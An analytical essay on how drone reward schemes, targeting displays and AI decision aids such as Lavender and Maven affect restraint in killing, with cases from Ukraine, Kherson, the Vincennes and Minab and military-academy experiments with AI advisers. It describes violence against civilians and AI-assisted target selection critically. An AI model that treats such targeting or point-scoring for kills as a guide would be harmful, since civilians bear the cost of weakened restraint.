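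### From a filmed strike to a new drone

Ukraine rewards drone units for what their pilots destroy. Brave1, a government defence technology agency, developed the scheme, which is called Army of Drones Bonus or ePoints. Ukraine first tested it in 2024.

A crew records its attack to claim points for its unit. The Washington Post reports that each claim needs at least two supporting videos, such as one from the attacking drone and one from a surveillance drone. The unit submits the videos, and DELTA, the Ukrainian military's battlefield management system, holds the record of the strike. Analysts in Kyiv then check the footage. One of them says in the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* that they sort targets into "hit" and "destroyed", which earn different numbers of points. The unit receives the points once the analysts accept the claim.

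The Ministry of Defence publishes a ranking of units by points, and in January 2026 the top ten were honoured at a ceremony with President Volodymyr Zelensky. Units spend their points on drones, ground robots, jamming equipment and other items in an online shop, Brave1 Market, and the ministry pays the manufacturers. These purchases supplement the army's normal supplies, so a unit with a poor score still receives some drones.

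Ukraine keeps the full list of point values secret and changes it often, but officials have disclosed some of them. The table gives the latest public figures, several of which may be out of date.

| Result | Reward | Date of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Infantryman killed | 12 points | 2025 |
| Drone operator killed | Twice as much as an infantryman | April 2026 |
| Soldier wounded | Earns points, but no separate value appears to be public | – |
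| Soldier captured | Ten times as much as a kill | 2025 |
| Tank | 40 points if destroyed, 20 if damaged | 2025 |
| Multiple rocket launcher | Up to 50 points | 2025 |

The reward for killing an infantryman rose from 2 points to 6 and then, in September 2025, to 12. If destroying a tank still earns 40 points, killing four soldiers now earns more than that, whereas it once took more than 20 kills. If capturing a soldier also still earns ten times as much as killing one, a capture is now worth 120 points.

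Ukraine's Ministry of Defence has extended the scheme beyond drones to snipers, army aviation and mobile air-defence teams, with extra points for new ways of using unmanned systems (*Updated e-Points system*). Laichter (2026), in *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones*, reports that on 4 December the ministry set the reward for shooting down jet-powered attack drones at five times that for slower, propeller-driven ones. Officials can use the points to direct attention to the threats that most worry them, including those that can be countered without killing anyone.

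In 2025, the programme recorded 820,000 targets hit. Euromaidan Press describes 240,000 of these as confirmed kills, but Zelensky's December figure of 35,000 included both killed and wounded soldiers, so the annual total may too. No full-year total for 2026 is available yet. In March, Ukraine reported more than 151,000 targets struck and over 35,000 Russians killed or seriously wounded. Verified strikes on personnel reached a record of more than 51,000 in November, 23 percent more than in October, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sets New Record With Over 51,000 Verified Strikes Against Russian Troops*. Ukraine estimated total Russian losses that month at over 68,000, including those without video evidence.

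The rewards are large. In the first year of Brave1 Market, units ordered equipment worth $1 billion, and more than 400 units received around 500,000 drones and other systems, Laichter reports. In mid-2026 Ukraine also introduced cash bonuses for kills and captures as part of a wider army reform. These go to the fighters themselves, whereas points buy equipment for their unit. Felber (2026), in *Ukraine-Krieg*, puts the payment for taking a prisoner at almost 2,000 Swiss francs.

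### A game, or a reason to follow the law?

Critics say that points, rankings and prizes turn killing into a game. A soldier named Dymytro told the BBC that the scheme came from a "twisted mental habit of turning everything into profit", including death. He also said that units spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits and attacked already disabled vehicles to earn more points.

Mykhailo Fedorov, who ran the scheme as digital minister and is now defence minister, defends it as a source of reliable data and a way to use scarce resources well. The head of Brave1, Andrii Hrytseniuk, said battlefield conditions required the higher reward for targeting Russian soldiers, since Russia had pulled back its vehicles and begun sending small groups on foot. Soldiers in two brigades told the BBC that the points helped them replace lost equipment, and one called the scheme decent motivation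 for exhausted men. Another thought it did nothing about the deeper problem of morale, because points would not stop soldiers from deserting.

The Veteran Hub interviews weaken the charge that pilots forget they are killing real people. But critics' concerns about points do not depend on that charge, because a pilot who knows this can still respond to a reward. Fedorov told the BBC, "When we change the point values, we can see how motivation changes." If he is right, points could also affect a pilot's decision about a doubtful target, since firing at a blurred figure may earn 12 points and letting him go earns none.

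The complaint about disabled vehicles suggests a graver risk with people. If killing a soldier earns more points than wounding him, a crew has a reason to attack a wounded man again, even though the law forbids attacks on someone whose wounds have left him defenceless. It is unclear whether the analysts award more points for killing than for wounding. The available accounts of the scheme do not show that crews have attacked wounded men for points.

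Two US Army lawyers argue in the Lieber Institute's *Ready Soldier One* (2025) that the points system can instead encourage units to follow the law. A unit that wants points must film its attack and submit the recording to someone outside the unit. The video can show whether the target was military and whether the crew took precautions, and it remains available if investigators later suspect a crime. If analysts award points only for lawful strikes, as the lawyers assume, a unit that follows the law gets better weapons, so compliance no longer seems like a disadvantage.

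The lawyers acknowledge that units might not submit footage of questionable attacks, that they might strike on incomplete information to earn points, and that the rewards could make killing seem trivial. They expect shortages to discourage hasty attacks, since a unit short of drones has to use them carefully. But successful attacks earn points towards new drones, so this check should weaken as units earn more of them. The lawyers also note that the system does not seem designed to let reviewers question operational decisions. An analyst who checks only whether a soldier is dead may never consider whether he was trying to surrender.

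The higher reward for prisoners is a better argument than the recording because it gives units a reason to spare someone. Ukraine values prisoners because it can exchange them, according to the BBC. The official totals list strikes and equipment but not captures, so they don't show whether the reward has led to more surrenders. A crew also needs a way to bring a prisoner in, which an FPV drone built to explode on impact doesn't provide.

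These totals do not distinguish the effect of points on restraint from their effect on supply. A unit that earns points gets more drones, so it will hit more people even if its pilots are as careful as before. Better tactics, more Russian assaults and more complete filming would also raise the count. The doubling of the reward for soldiers in September 2025 does not isolate the effect on restraint either, because Ukraine made the change when Russia was sending more small infantry groups, and pilots would have found more soldiers to attack anyway. A fair test would compare units with similar supplies and targets under different rewards, and count the attacks they called off.

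### The attacks on civilians around Kherson

Russian drone operators killed people in the southern Ukrainian city of Kherson even though they could see them clearly. Kherson lies on the right bank of the Dnipro River, and Russian forces hold the left. From July 2024, operators across the river repeatedly attacked people who were walking, cycling, driving or waiting for a bus, according to *They are hunting us* (2025), a report by the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine. The UN Human Rights Council set up the commission in 2022 to investigate violations in the war.

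Its investigators interviewed 91 people from the affected areas and examined more than 300 public videos of attacks, 124 of which they were able to locate. Most attacks took place in daylight. Many of the drones were commercial models that could hover and drop explosives, so their operators had longer to look than an FPV pilot in a final dive. One operator followed a 23-year-old woman on a bicycle and dropped an explosive that injured her leg. A 47-year-old woman walking her dog tried to hide from two drones under a bush, but explosives landed on either side of her. Operators also struck ambulances, and in some attacks on cars they waited until the passengers opened the doors.

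The investigators found no military personnel or equipment present at the incidents they examined. They concluded that the operators could see their targets were civilians and attacked them intentionally. Because the attacks followed the same pattern for months across a wide area, the investigators also found that they were part of an organised policy. They classed the attacks as war crimes and as murder amounting to a crime against humanity.

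By October 2025, the area under attack had grown from about 100 kilometres of riverbank to more than 300, across three provinces. According to a further report by the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine (2025), local authorities had counted more than 200 civilians killed and 2,000 injured since July 2024. Residents said operators attacked houses after seeing signs of life there, and one woman no longer hung her laundry outside. The investigators wrote that the live cameras left "no doubt about the knowledge and intent of the perpetrators". By then they had also concluded that the attacks were meant to drive people out and amounted to the crime of forcible transfer.

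Russian Telegram channels published the drones' videos, many set to music and styled like video games. The Commission linked these channels to the units involved. The channels called the operators "hunters" and declared part of the area a "red zone" in which any movement was a target. The Predator crew had mistaken travellers for the Taliban, but an operator who accepted the "red zone" label could attack a cyclist without believing the cyclist was a soldier.

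Filming an attack can restrain an operator who expects an honest reviewer to punish unlawful strikes, but the videos from around Kherson also suggest that filming alone does not deter crimes. People close to the operators used the recordings to boast and to frighten residents, and the Commission knew of no Russian effort to stop them.

The Commission relied on victims, witnesses, officials and published footage. It had no accounts from the pilots, and Russia did not answer its questions, so the findings do not establish what the operators felt or whether any of them refused. The channels chose which videos to post, and they had little reason to show an operator recognising a civilian and turning away. The Commission could not confirm or dismiss Russian allegations that Ukrainian drones had attacked civilians in occupied areas, because it had no access to those areas and Russia did not cooperate.

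### Accepting a surrender

Drone operators have also spared people they could see. In the best-documented example, a Russian soldier surrendering near Bakhmut raised his hands, and a Ukrainian pilot dropped him a note. In January 2026, three Russians surrendered to a ground robot. A few months later, Zelensky said that Russian troops had surrendered a whole position to drones and ground robots with no Ukrainian infantry present. He gave no place or date, and The Washington Post could not verify the claim.

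The soldier in the Spartan Brigade's video also raised his hands, but he ran, and the law protects a surrendering soldier only if he does not try to escape. His running also makes it uncertain whether he wanted to surrender, and the pilot had almost no time to find out. At Bakhmut, the drones could hover while the soldier signalled and the Ukrainians decided what to do. An FPV drone in its final dive cannot drop a note or wait for an answer. A pilot who wanted to accept a surrender might only be able to steer the drone into the ground nearby.

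Seeing a victim clearly is therefore not enough to restrain an attacker. Around Kherson, clear video helped Russian operators chase people who were trying to hide, and they could hardly have singled out a woman on a bicycle without it. At Bakhmut, a similar view let a Ukrainian pilot recognise that a man had given up. That pilot had a commander willing to take a prisoner and a practical way to bring him in, while the Russian operators worked under a policy of targeting civilians.

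A clear picture may still encourage restraint in operators who already have a reason to spare the person they see. The crew that left the occupied building alone had orders not to harm the civilians in its basement, and wanted to obey them. These cases cannot show how much the picture contributed, because the pilots also differed in their orders, drones and the people they were watching. They also cannot show how often a clear picture makes a difference, because people on each side published only the footage that suited them.

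## Software that proposes targets, from the Tomahawk display to Maven

A Ukrainian FPV pilot usually attacks someone whom a colleague has found on video. Software can also find targets, and the officer who approves or rejects them may see a person or a building only as an entry on a list. Mary Cummings proposed the idea of a moral buffer with simpler displays in mind, about two decades before reports of AI-generated target lists in Gaza and Iran.

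### The Tomahawk display

The Tomahawk is an American cruise missile that can hit a target about 1,000 miles away. Early versions took a long time to plan for and could not change target after launch. In the early 2000s the US Navy was developing the Tactical Tomahawk, which a controller could redirect in flight. According to Cummings and Guerlain's *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, the Navy wanted a system in which a single strike might involve up to 128 missiles, and some would circle until a new target appeared, such as an anti-aircraft launcher that had just begun transmitting.

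Cummings and Guerlain's prototype display was a table with a row for each missile and a column for each target, such as a bridge, a runway or a communications centre. A new target appeared as a red column. If a missile could reach it, the cell showed how much time the controller had left to send it there. As they describe it, the table gave no information about the people at the targets.

Cummings (2003), in *Ethical and social issues in the design of weapon control computer interfaces*, worried that people who could redirect such a weapon with a mouse click might decide too quickly, without thinking through the consequences. She returned to the problem in *Creating moral buffers in weapon control interface design* (2004) and set out the argument in more detail in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006).

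Cummings first argues from distance that a controller who sees only symbols knows in theory that people may suffer, but does not see or hear it. She relied on Grossman, who had described screens and thermal sights as a psychological buffer, and on Milgram's obedience experiments. She overstated the effect of seeing the victim, because she took her figure from the version of the experiment in which participants also had to hold the victim's hand to the shock plate.

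People tend to feel less responsible for a task when they work in a group, and Cummings suggested that a computer can become one more member of the group. This is more likely when software does a lot by itself and gives little feedback. Airline pilots have asked about their flight computers, "What is it doing?" In a small study she cites, interviews with 29 computer science students suggested that even they held computers partly responsible for computer errors.

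Finally, people may come to treat the software as an authority. Cummings's example is APACHE, a hospital system that estimates when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant it only as an aid. But if its advice is usually right, overworked doctors may start to follow it by default and tell themselves that the computer decided to end life support. An officer approving targets could reason the same way.

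Cummings distinguished a moral buffer from Bandura's moral disengagement. Disengagement is a mental process, and a buffer is an object or procedure that makes disengagement easier. The distinction is useful because a designer can change a buffer such as a display. In a draft of the 2006 paper, Cummings added that the buffer's effect would matter most for highly trained officers with the authority to refuse a launch. In older systems, a commander decided whether to launch and someone junior pressed the button.

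Cummings thought that several features of a display could weaken users' sense of responsibility. One military program for planning missile strikes had a cheerful cartoon dog as its help feature, which she feared would make planning people's deaths feel like a game. She also warned against displays that demand a very quick decision, and against automation that leaves people little to do except watch. She favoured keeping people actively involved in the decision, even if this was less efficient, and having as few people as possible share that decision. She also wanted users to be accountable for their choices, citing an experiment from 2000 in which people who had to justify their performance in a flight simulator made fewer errors from trusting the automation.

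None of this evidence directly tests restraint. Cummings argued from accidents, medical software and older psychology, and reported no experiment in which one display made people more willing to attack than another. Her concern about the dog is plausible, but she offered no evidence that anyone planned a strike less carefully because of it.

She and Guerlain studied a different problem in their test of the Tomahawk display. They gave 64 engineering students printed versions of the table and asked them to choose a missile for a new target, once with the software's ranking of the missiles and once without it. Half of the students received intelligence that the software could not take into account, which made its ranking wrong.

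Students decided faster with the ranking but were not significantly more accurate overall. They made more mistakes when the ranking was wrong than when it was right. This looks like automation bias, though students who received the extra intelligence also had a harder problem to solve. Cummings and Guerlain acknowledge that their test does not establish the cause. They dropped the rankings from their next prototype but kept the software that worked out which missiles could reach the target. The students only chose which missile to send, and nobody asked them whether the target should be attacked.

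### An airliner as a symbol

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship had some of the most advanced equipment in the US Navy, but the officers deciding whether to fire knew the aircraft only as a symbol on a screen, with a number and other data attached. Hew's *Preserving a combat commander's moral agency* reconstructs how those symbols misled them.

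The airliner took off at 10:17 from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. The ship's radar picked it up, and the crew sent it a radio signal requesting identification. The airliner replied with a code that generally indicates a civilian flight. Three minutes later, the equipment registered a code that Iranian military aircraft regularly used, and the crew classified the approaching aircraft as military.

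The second code had probably come from another aircraft. Someone had set the display to show replies beside the airliner's symbol, but the equipment seems to have still been requesting replies from aircraft near the airport. Investigators never officially confirmed this explanation. If it is right, the display combined two accurate signals, an approaching aircraft and an Iranian military code, and made the airliner appear to be a military aircraft.

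The crew also believed that the airliner was descending towards them, although it was climbing. Cummings blames the display, which did not show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. The crew had to calculate this themselves during combat by comparing readings from different times. According to Cummings, the investigation found nothing wrong with the ship's hardware or software.

Hew emphasises a mix-up over track numbers. The Vincennes had first labelled the airliner 4474, but a nearby frigate was tracking it as 4131, and when the two records merged, the airliner kept the frigate's number. The system then gave 4474 to another aircraft, which was descending over the Gulf of Oman. When the airliner was within 20 nautical miles, the captain asked, "What is 4474 doing?" At least one crew member seems to have typed in 4474 and read the data for the wrong aircraft. The two explanations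 are compatible, since different people may have looked at different data.

As at Uruzgan, these errors misled the attackers about whom they were attacking. The Vincennes case therefore suggests that a display can leave people with little reason to hesitate, but it is only weak evidence that a display makes them more willing to kill civilians. The Predator crew had at least seen small figures beside the vehicles and argued about their age, whereas the captain of the Vincennes could not see the passengers.

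Hew draws a more radical conclusion using the Chinese Room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook. His answers make sense to the people outside, but he doesn't understand what he is writing. Hew argues that a commander who handles symbols without understanding them, or who cannot check whether they are true, is not fully a moral agent and so cannot fairly be praised or blamed. Responsibility might then pass to those who designed or authorised the system, though Hew knows of no established procedure for dividing it.

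This goes further than the case allows. The captain was asking about the aircraft approaching his ship, and his meaning was lost when someone typed in the number he gave. Hew acknowledges that he could not show that the captain himself was processing symbols mindlessly. His conclusion is also awkward for anyone who shares Cummings's fear that officers would feel excused by the computer, because on Hew's view a sufficiently bad computer really would excuse them.

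During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries accidentally shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Cummings writes that the software gave operators ten seconds to veto its solution, and that the displays were confusing and often wrong. On a widely used ten-level scale of automation, this is level 6, at which the computer acts unless someone stops it. At level 5, it acts only if someone approves, so an operator's hesitation delays the attack instead of letting it go ahead.

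### Lavender

The crew of the Vincennes had to identify an aircraft flying towards them. More recent software may propose people as targets when they pose no threat at that moment. In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to propose such targets in Gaza. The reporter, Yuval Abraham, drew on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

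According to the officers, Lavender at one point marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The army reportedly checked a sample, found that the system was right about 90 percent of the time, and then allowed officers to rely on its lists. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, did dozens a day, and added nothing except a stamp of approval. The main check was whether the target was a man. The officers also said that early in the war the army would accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, and more than 100 in a strike on a senior commander.

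The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army could attack. It also said that analysts had to examine each target independently and that officers assessed the expected harm to civilians before each strike. Neither side has published records that would let outsiders check how long the reviews took.

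If the officers' account is accurate, it comes close to what Cummings predicted. One of them said that the machine worked coldly, which made things easier. But he also saw that coldness as a safeguard, because he trusted a statistical procedure more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. People, not software, choose how many civilian deaths an army will accept, and an allowance of 15 or 20 would weaken restraint even if analysts had compiled the whole target list by hand.

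### Maven and the school at Minab

Maven Smart System, from the American company Palantir, combines intelligence and helps officers find and choose targets. The United States used it in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, but did not directly create targets. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war, according to a White House count cited in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

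On the first morning of the war, a missile hit the Shajarah Tayyiba elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The number of dead is uncertain. Michigan Public (2026) put it at at least 165 civilians, and Iranian state media said that 168 children and 14 adults had died. Many people immediately blamed AI for the strike.

The Pentagon has not published an official explanation. In March, an unnamed American official said that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault and that a formal investigation would interview everyone from the planners to those who carried out the strike, Michigan Public reported. US Central Command, which ran the war, declined to discuss whether AI had played a part, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The investigators sent Central Command their findings in April, according to a report carried by KEYT. More than 120 days after the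 strike, the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released the findings, the Associated Press reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

In July, Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026) reported that members of Congress had demanded the findings. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would withhold them until after the November midterm elections. The Pentagon had still not released anything by November 26, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), and it appears to have released nothing by early December.

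The public therefore knows about the cause mostly from officials who spoke anonymously to reporters. Those who spoke to The New York Times in March thought new technology was unlikely to be responsible and suspected ordinary human error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported the same view. KEYT's sources said the military had relied at least partly on outdated intelligence that described the site as a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. They also said the failures behind the strike went back years. According to The Decoder, the military missed a note saying the site was a school. Later reports, also citing officials, added ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI to the causes.

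Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Both companies have an interest in these answers, and neither answer shows whether Maven proposed the school or what the person who approved the strike saw on the screen.

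Blaming "humans, not AI" is too simple. Someone may have failed to update a record years ago, software may have turned the record into a proposed target, and an officer may have approved the proposal because it looked complete. The officer could have seen a military label on a school that was no longer a military building, much as the Vincennes crew saw a military code beside a civilian aircraft. If so, a moral buffer would have contributed to the deaths even though the software worked as its makers intended. This is conjecture, and the unpublished findings could refute it.

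Maven's accuracy at recognising objects may have had little to do with the error at Minab. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, first published in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified about 60 percent of objects, and less than 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Those figures are more than two years old, and the system may have improved since. More importantly, if the press accounts are right, the error came from an old record of what the building was for, and software can recognise a building correctly without any information about who is inside.

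### Seconds per target

Claims about rushed approvals are easier to judge if we calculate the average time available for each target, which is the length of the shift divided by the number of approvals. An officer who approves 240 targets in an eight-hour shift, working without a break, has an average of two minutes for each. The last column of the table below is a rough guess at what someone could check in the time available.

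| Approvals in 8 hours | Time for each | What an officer could plausibly check |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 10 minutes | Recent images, a public map, notes on the site, a question to an analyst |
| 240 | 2 minutes | The summary, the age of the intelligence, one recent image |
| 480 | 1 minute | The summary and a quick look at an image |
| 1,440 | 20 seconds | A name, a category, and whether the target is a man |

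The officer who described his work with Lavender said that he did dozens of targets a day. At 20 seconds each, approving 60 would take only 20 minutes, but with no other duties he could have spent eight minutes on each in an eight-hour shift. Unless other work filled the rest of his day, the number of targets does not explain why he looked so briefly. He may have trusted the list, or his commanders may not have wanted a closer check, and a longer shift would not fix either problem.

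The American total in Iran averages about 342 targets a day. One officer reviewing all of them in eight hours would have had 84 seconds for each, while ten officers sharing them would have had 14 minutes. The number of people who approved targets is not public. Planners had probably also prepared many fixed targets before the war, so the daily number of strikes does not show how carefully anyone checked them. An officer can read a note about a school in a few seconds if it is on the screen, but could easily miss it even in ten minutes if finding it means searching another database.

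Software also proposes targets faster, so it can make more errors in total even if its error rate is lower. Suppose human analysts propose 50 targets and 10 percent are wrong, while software proposes 500 and 4 percent are wrong. The analysts make 5 mistakes and the software makes 20. If reviewers catch half of the mistakes in each list, the software's list leads to four times as many wrongful attacks. Semafor makes a similar point, that automation allows more strikes and could therefore produce deadly errors on a large scale.

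### Cold killing and hot killing

Renic and Schwarz (2023) argue in *Crimes of Dispassion* that highly systematic killing erodes moral restraint, and that autonomous weapons are systematic by nature. Their objection goes beyond haste and error. Much of their argument would also apply to an officer approving a machine's list of targets.

Renic and Schwarz build on the work of the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who in 1973 described three conditions that weaken people's inhibitions against taking part in mass violence. Under authorisation, people leave the moral judgement to a superior. Renic and Schwarz argue that a computer can have similar authority because it seems neutral and more rational than its user, whatever the user's rank. Through routinisation, killing becomes a series of small tasks that people try to do well, with fewer moments when anyone has to ask whether it is right. Through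 dehumanisation, people come to see the victims as a category. An intelligence source told a reporter that analysts in the American drone programme stopped using a target's name and called him a "selector".

Renic and Schwarz argue that dehumanisation is built into autonomous weapons. The software classifies a person by comparing data with patterns it has learned, and the result is a probability. The person cannot explain himself or appeal to anyone's mercy. Renic and Schwarz also think the process degrades the operator, who becomes a component with a few seconds to act. They accept that people often fail to show judgement and mercy in war, but object that a machine lacks the capacity for either.

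Renic and Schwarz support this with historical examples. In the Boer War, British forces swept the countryside in drives organised like a sporting shoot and measured success by a weekly "bag" of people killed, captured or wounded. In Vietnam, American commanders measured progress by body count, which encouraged soldiers to treat almost anyone in local dress as an enemy. They also discuss the Nazi camps, but say they do not regard autonomous weapons as morally equivalent.

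Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that anger, fear and revenge cause many of the worst crimes in war. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that engineers can design machines without emotions that cloud judgement. In 2021, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence concluded that such weapons could improve compliance with the law of war if people designed, tested and used them properly. Other defenders say the machine does not really decide anything, because it only carries out rules people give it. Some add that autonomous weapons could spare soldiers the moral injury of killing.

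The attacks around Kherson support the case for autonomous weapons, since a weapon that could attack only tanks would have left the cyclists alone. But commanders would choose what it could attack, and those who tolerated a "red zone" there could program it to attack anything that moved, with no human operator who might refuse out of pity. A machine without anger would also lack the sympathy that the pilot at Bakhmut felt, so someone would have to anticipate surrender and program the weapon to recognise it.

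Renic and Schwarz's history has a different weakness, which is that they chose cases in which systematic killing went badly wrong, and these cannot show how often systems have restrained people. Some systems clearly have done so. Rules led British Reaper crews to abandon shots, and the military lawyer at Kandahar, whose routine job was to question strikes, judged the Uruzgan vehicles better than the Predator crew did. Renic and Schwarz accept that the rules of war are themselves a kind of system. In both the Boer War and Vietnam, commanders rewarded killing and defined the enemy broadly, and an army could avoid both mistakes while using software.

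They are more convincing about routine. A rule can only stop attacks that its author foresaw, so a person has to notice the others. An officer who approves hundreds of similar entries has less chance to notice them than one who prepares a single strike. It is still unknown whether officers who work this way become more willing to kill. *Conscientious Centaurs*, an article from Marine Corps University, found little research on how autonomous weapons might affect their users morally and psychologically.

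### Designing for refusal

The person who presses the last button may know almost nothing about the target, so requiring a human to press it is not enough. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* points out that "meaningful human control" could mean only that someone starts the launch, perhaps from thousands of miles away. Several researchers have therefore proposed changes to what operators see and do before they approve an attack.

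One proposal is to show information without recommending an action. Cummings and Guerlain cite an experiment in which pilots dealt with ice on their aircraft. Compared with pilots who had no computer advice, those given correct advice did better and those given wrong advice did worse. The researchers recommended displays that only describe the situation unless the advice is perfectly reliable. A targeting display built this way would show what is known about a building and how old the information is, without a score that encourages the operator to approve a strike. It would also be slower, and armies buy this software largely for its speed.

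Hew wants commanders to be able to check that their sensors are working and pointing at the right thing, and crews to talk about "the inbound aircraft", not just a number. These changes might have prevented the Vincennes errors. He says he has identified a hazard but has not proved that any particular remedy works. In *Design for responsibility*, de Greef and Leveringhaus (2015) propose a partnership between operator and machine that would protect the operator's ability to perceive what is morally at stake.

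Training helps, but it has limits. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends standards for how well users must understand a system. It compares Airbus and Boeing aircraft and concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots, and that no single design philosophy is perfect.

Software could also look for reasons not to attack. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts want software to compare military databases with public services such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to review. If Minab's school appeared on a public map, such a check might have saved it. But officers might come to treat the absence of a warning as proof that a target was safe to strike, which would be another example of automation bias.

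Cummings's advice to involve as few people as possible seems to conflict with what happened before the Uruzgan strike, when the one person who asked the right question had only just arrived. The two are compatible if the additional person has a separate job. Five officers who all approve the same target list may each rely on the others, but an officer whose only task is to find mistakes cannot treat another's approval as a reason to stop looking. That officer would also need enough time, access to the original intelligence and the power to stop the strike. Armies could test the arrangement cheaply by secretly adding schools and clinics to practice lists and counting how many each team rejects.

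## Cadets firing with an AI's advice: the Brussels experiments

Cummings predicted that advice from software would make officers feel less responsible for an attack, but she had no experiment in which anyone decided whether to kill. Adriana Salatino, Arthur Prével, Emilie Caspar and Salvatore Lo Bue have since run several such experiments at Belgium's Royal Military Academy in Brussels. Cadets play drone operators and decide whether to attack, sometimes with advice from what they are told is an intelligent system.

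### The radar grid

*Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023) describes the pilot version, in which only allied soldiers were at risk. Thirty-one cadets who had already studied some law of war looked at a grid of 2,500 squares representing a radar display. Each of 100 grey squares represented a group of ten allies, and a white square, if present, represented an enemy. The cadet had 15 seconds to press one key to attack or another to hold fire, and then confirmed or changed the choice. A tone followed after a short delay, and the cadet estimated its length.

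A third of the trials had no enemy, and another third had an enemy with no allies nearby. In the remaining, morally hard trials, an attack put 10, 20 or 30 allies at risk, with a 10 to 50 percent chance of killing them. If the cadet held fire, the enemy would kill five allies. With 20 allies at a 40 percent risk, for example, an attack would kill eight on average, so holding fire was better. At a 10 percent risk, it would kill two on average, so attacking was better.

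Each cadet completed 45 trials with each of three displays. One marked only the danger area around the enemy. Another added a coloured scale showing the risk to allies. The third marked the danger area and recommended the choice with the lower expected losses, without explaining the calculation.

Cadets attacked in 99 percent of the trials with an enemy and no risk, in 1 percent of those with no enemy, and in 54 percent of the hard ones. They took an average of 4.6 seconds on each hard trial, twice as long as when an attack was safe. The type of display did not significantly affect how often they attacked.

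| Help on the display | Choices with the lowest expected losses, all trials | Stated responsibility (−100 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Danger area only | 94.1% | 84 |
| Danger area and risk scale | 92.6% | 72 |
| Danger area and recommendation | 95.8% | 59 |

Salatino and colleagues concluded that the recommendations had changed moral choices, but their evidence is weak. Cadets made significantly better choices with a recommendation than with the risk scale, but not significantly better ones than with the danger area alone. The attack rate could hardly have shown an effect either. Of the 15 combinations of numbers and risk in the hard trials, seven favoured attacking, seven favoured holding fire and one was a tie. A cadet who obeyed every recommendation would therefore have attacked about half the time, as would one who ignored them and did the arithmetic.

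Stated responsibility changed much more, falling by 12 points when the display showed a risk scale, even though the scale recommended no action. This complicates the proposal that targeting displays should describe the situation without recommending an action, since description alone may make operators feel less responsible. But even with recommendations, the average responsibility rating was well above the midpoint, so the cadets still regarded the decisions as largely their own.

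### An aggressive adviser and a conservative one

To test whether advice changes how often people fire, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) used AI advisers that each leaned one way. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, they had cadets weigh the presence of enemies against the risk of collateral damage, with no AI in one block of trials, an "aggressive" AI in another and a "conservative" AI in the third. Each block again mixed morally hard trials with two kinds of easy ones.

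In the hard trials, the advice influenced the cadets' decisions. They also said they felt less responsible when they worked with either AI than when they worked alone. An indirect measure of their sense of agency was higher in the hard trials than in the easy ones.

An adviser can influence a decision to fire without causing harm. One that leans towards holding fire can increase restraint, though more restraint is not always better. In the radar task, a system that always recommended holding fire would have led to allied deaths in seven of the 15 hard combinations.

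Restraint is also easy to reverse if an operator holds fire mainly because the software recommends it, since someone can change the software's advice without persuading the operator. The lower responsibility ratings with both advisers make this more worrying, because an operator who relies on the system for caution may be less cautious when it recommends an attack.

### Measuring the sense of agency

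The Brussels team measured agency explicitly by asking participants how responsible they felt, on a scale from −100 ("not responsible at all") to 100 ("entirely responsible"). These answers are easy to interpret, but people may adjust them to look good, so the team also used an implicit measure.

When people press a key and hear a tone shortly afterwards, they tend to judge the delay as shorter than it was. Psychologists call this intentional binding, because early experiments found it when people acted deliberately but not when their movements were involuntary. Many researchers therefore treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency. In a 2012 flight simulation, Berberian and colleagues found that the effect weakened as automation increased.

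In the pilot experiment, the real delay was 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds, with an intended average of 500. Cadets' estimates averaged about 353 milliseconds when an attack was safe and 381 milliseconds in the hard trials. By this measure, they had less agency when the choice was hard, which is the opposite of the 2025 result.

Salatino and colleagues acknowledge that a programming flaw may have caused the difference. The script did not guarantee that each type of trial had the same mix of delays. Replacing a single 200-millisecond delay with an 800-millisecond one raises the average of 15 trials by 40 milliseconds, which is more than the difference between the estimates. These imbalances should largely cancel out across 31 cadets if each had a different random order, but the result is still too uncertain to weigh against the later one.

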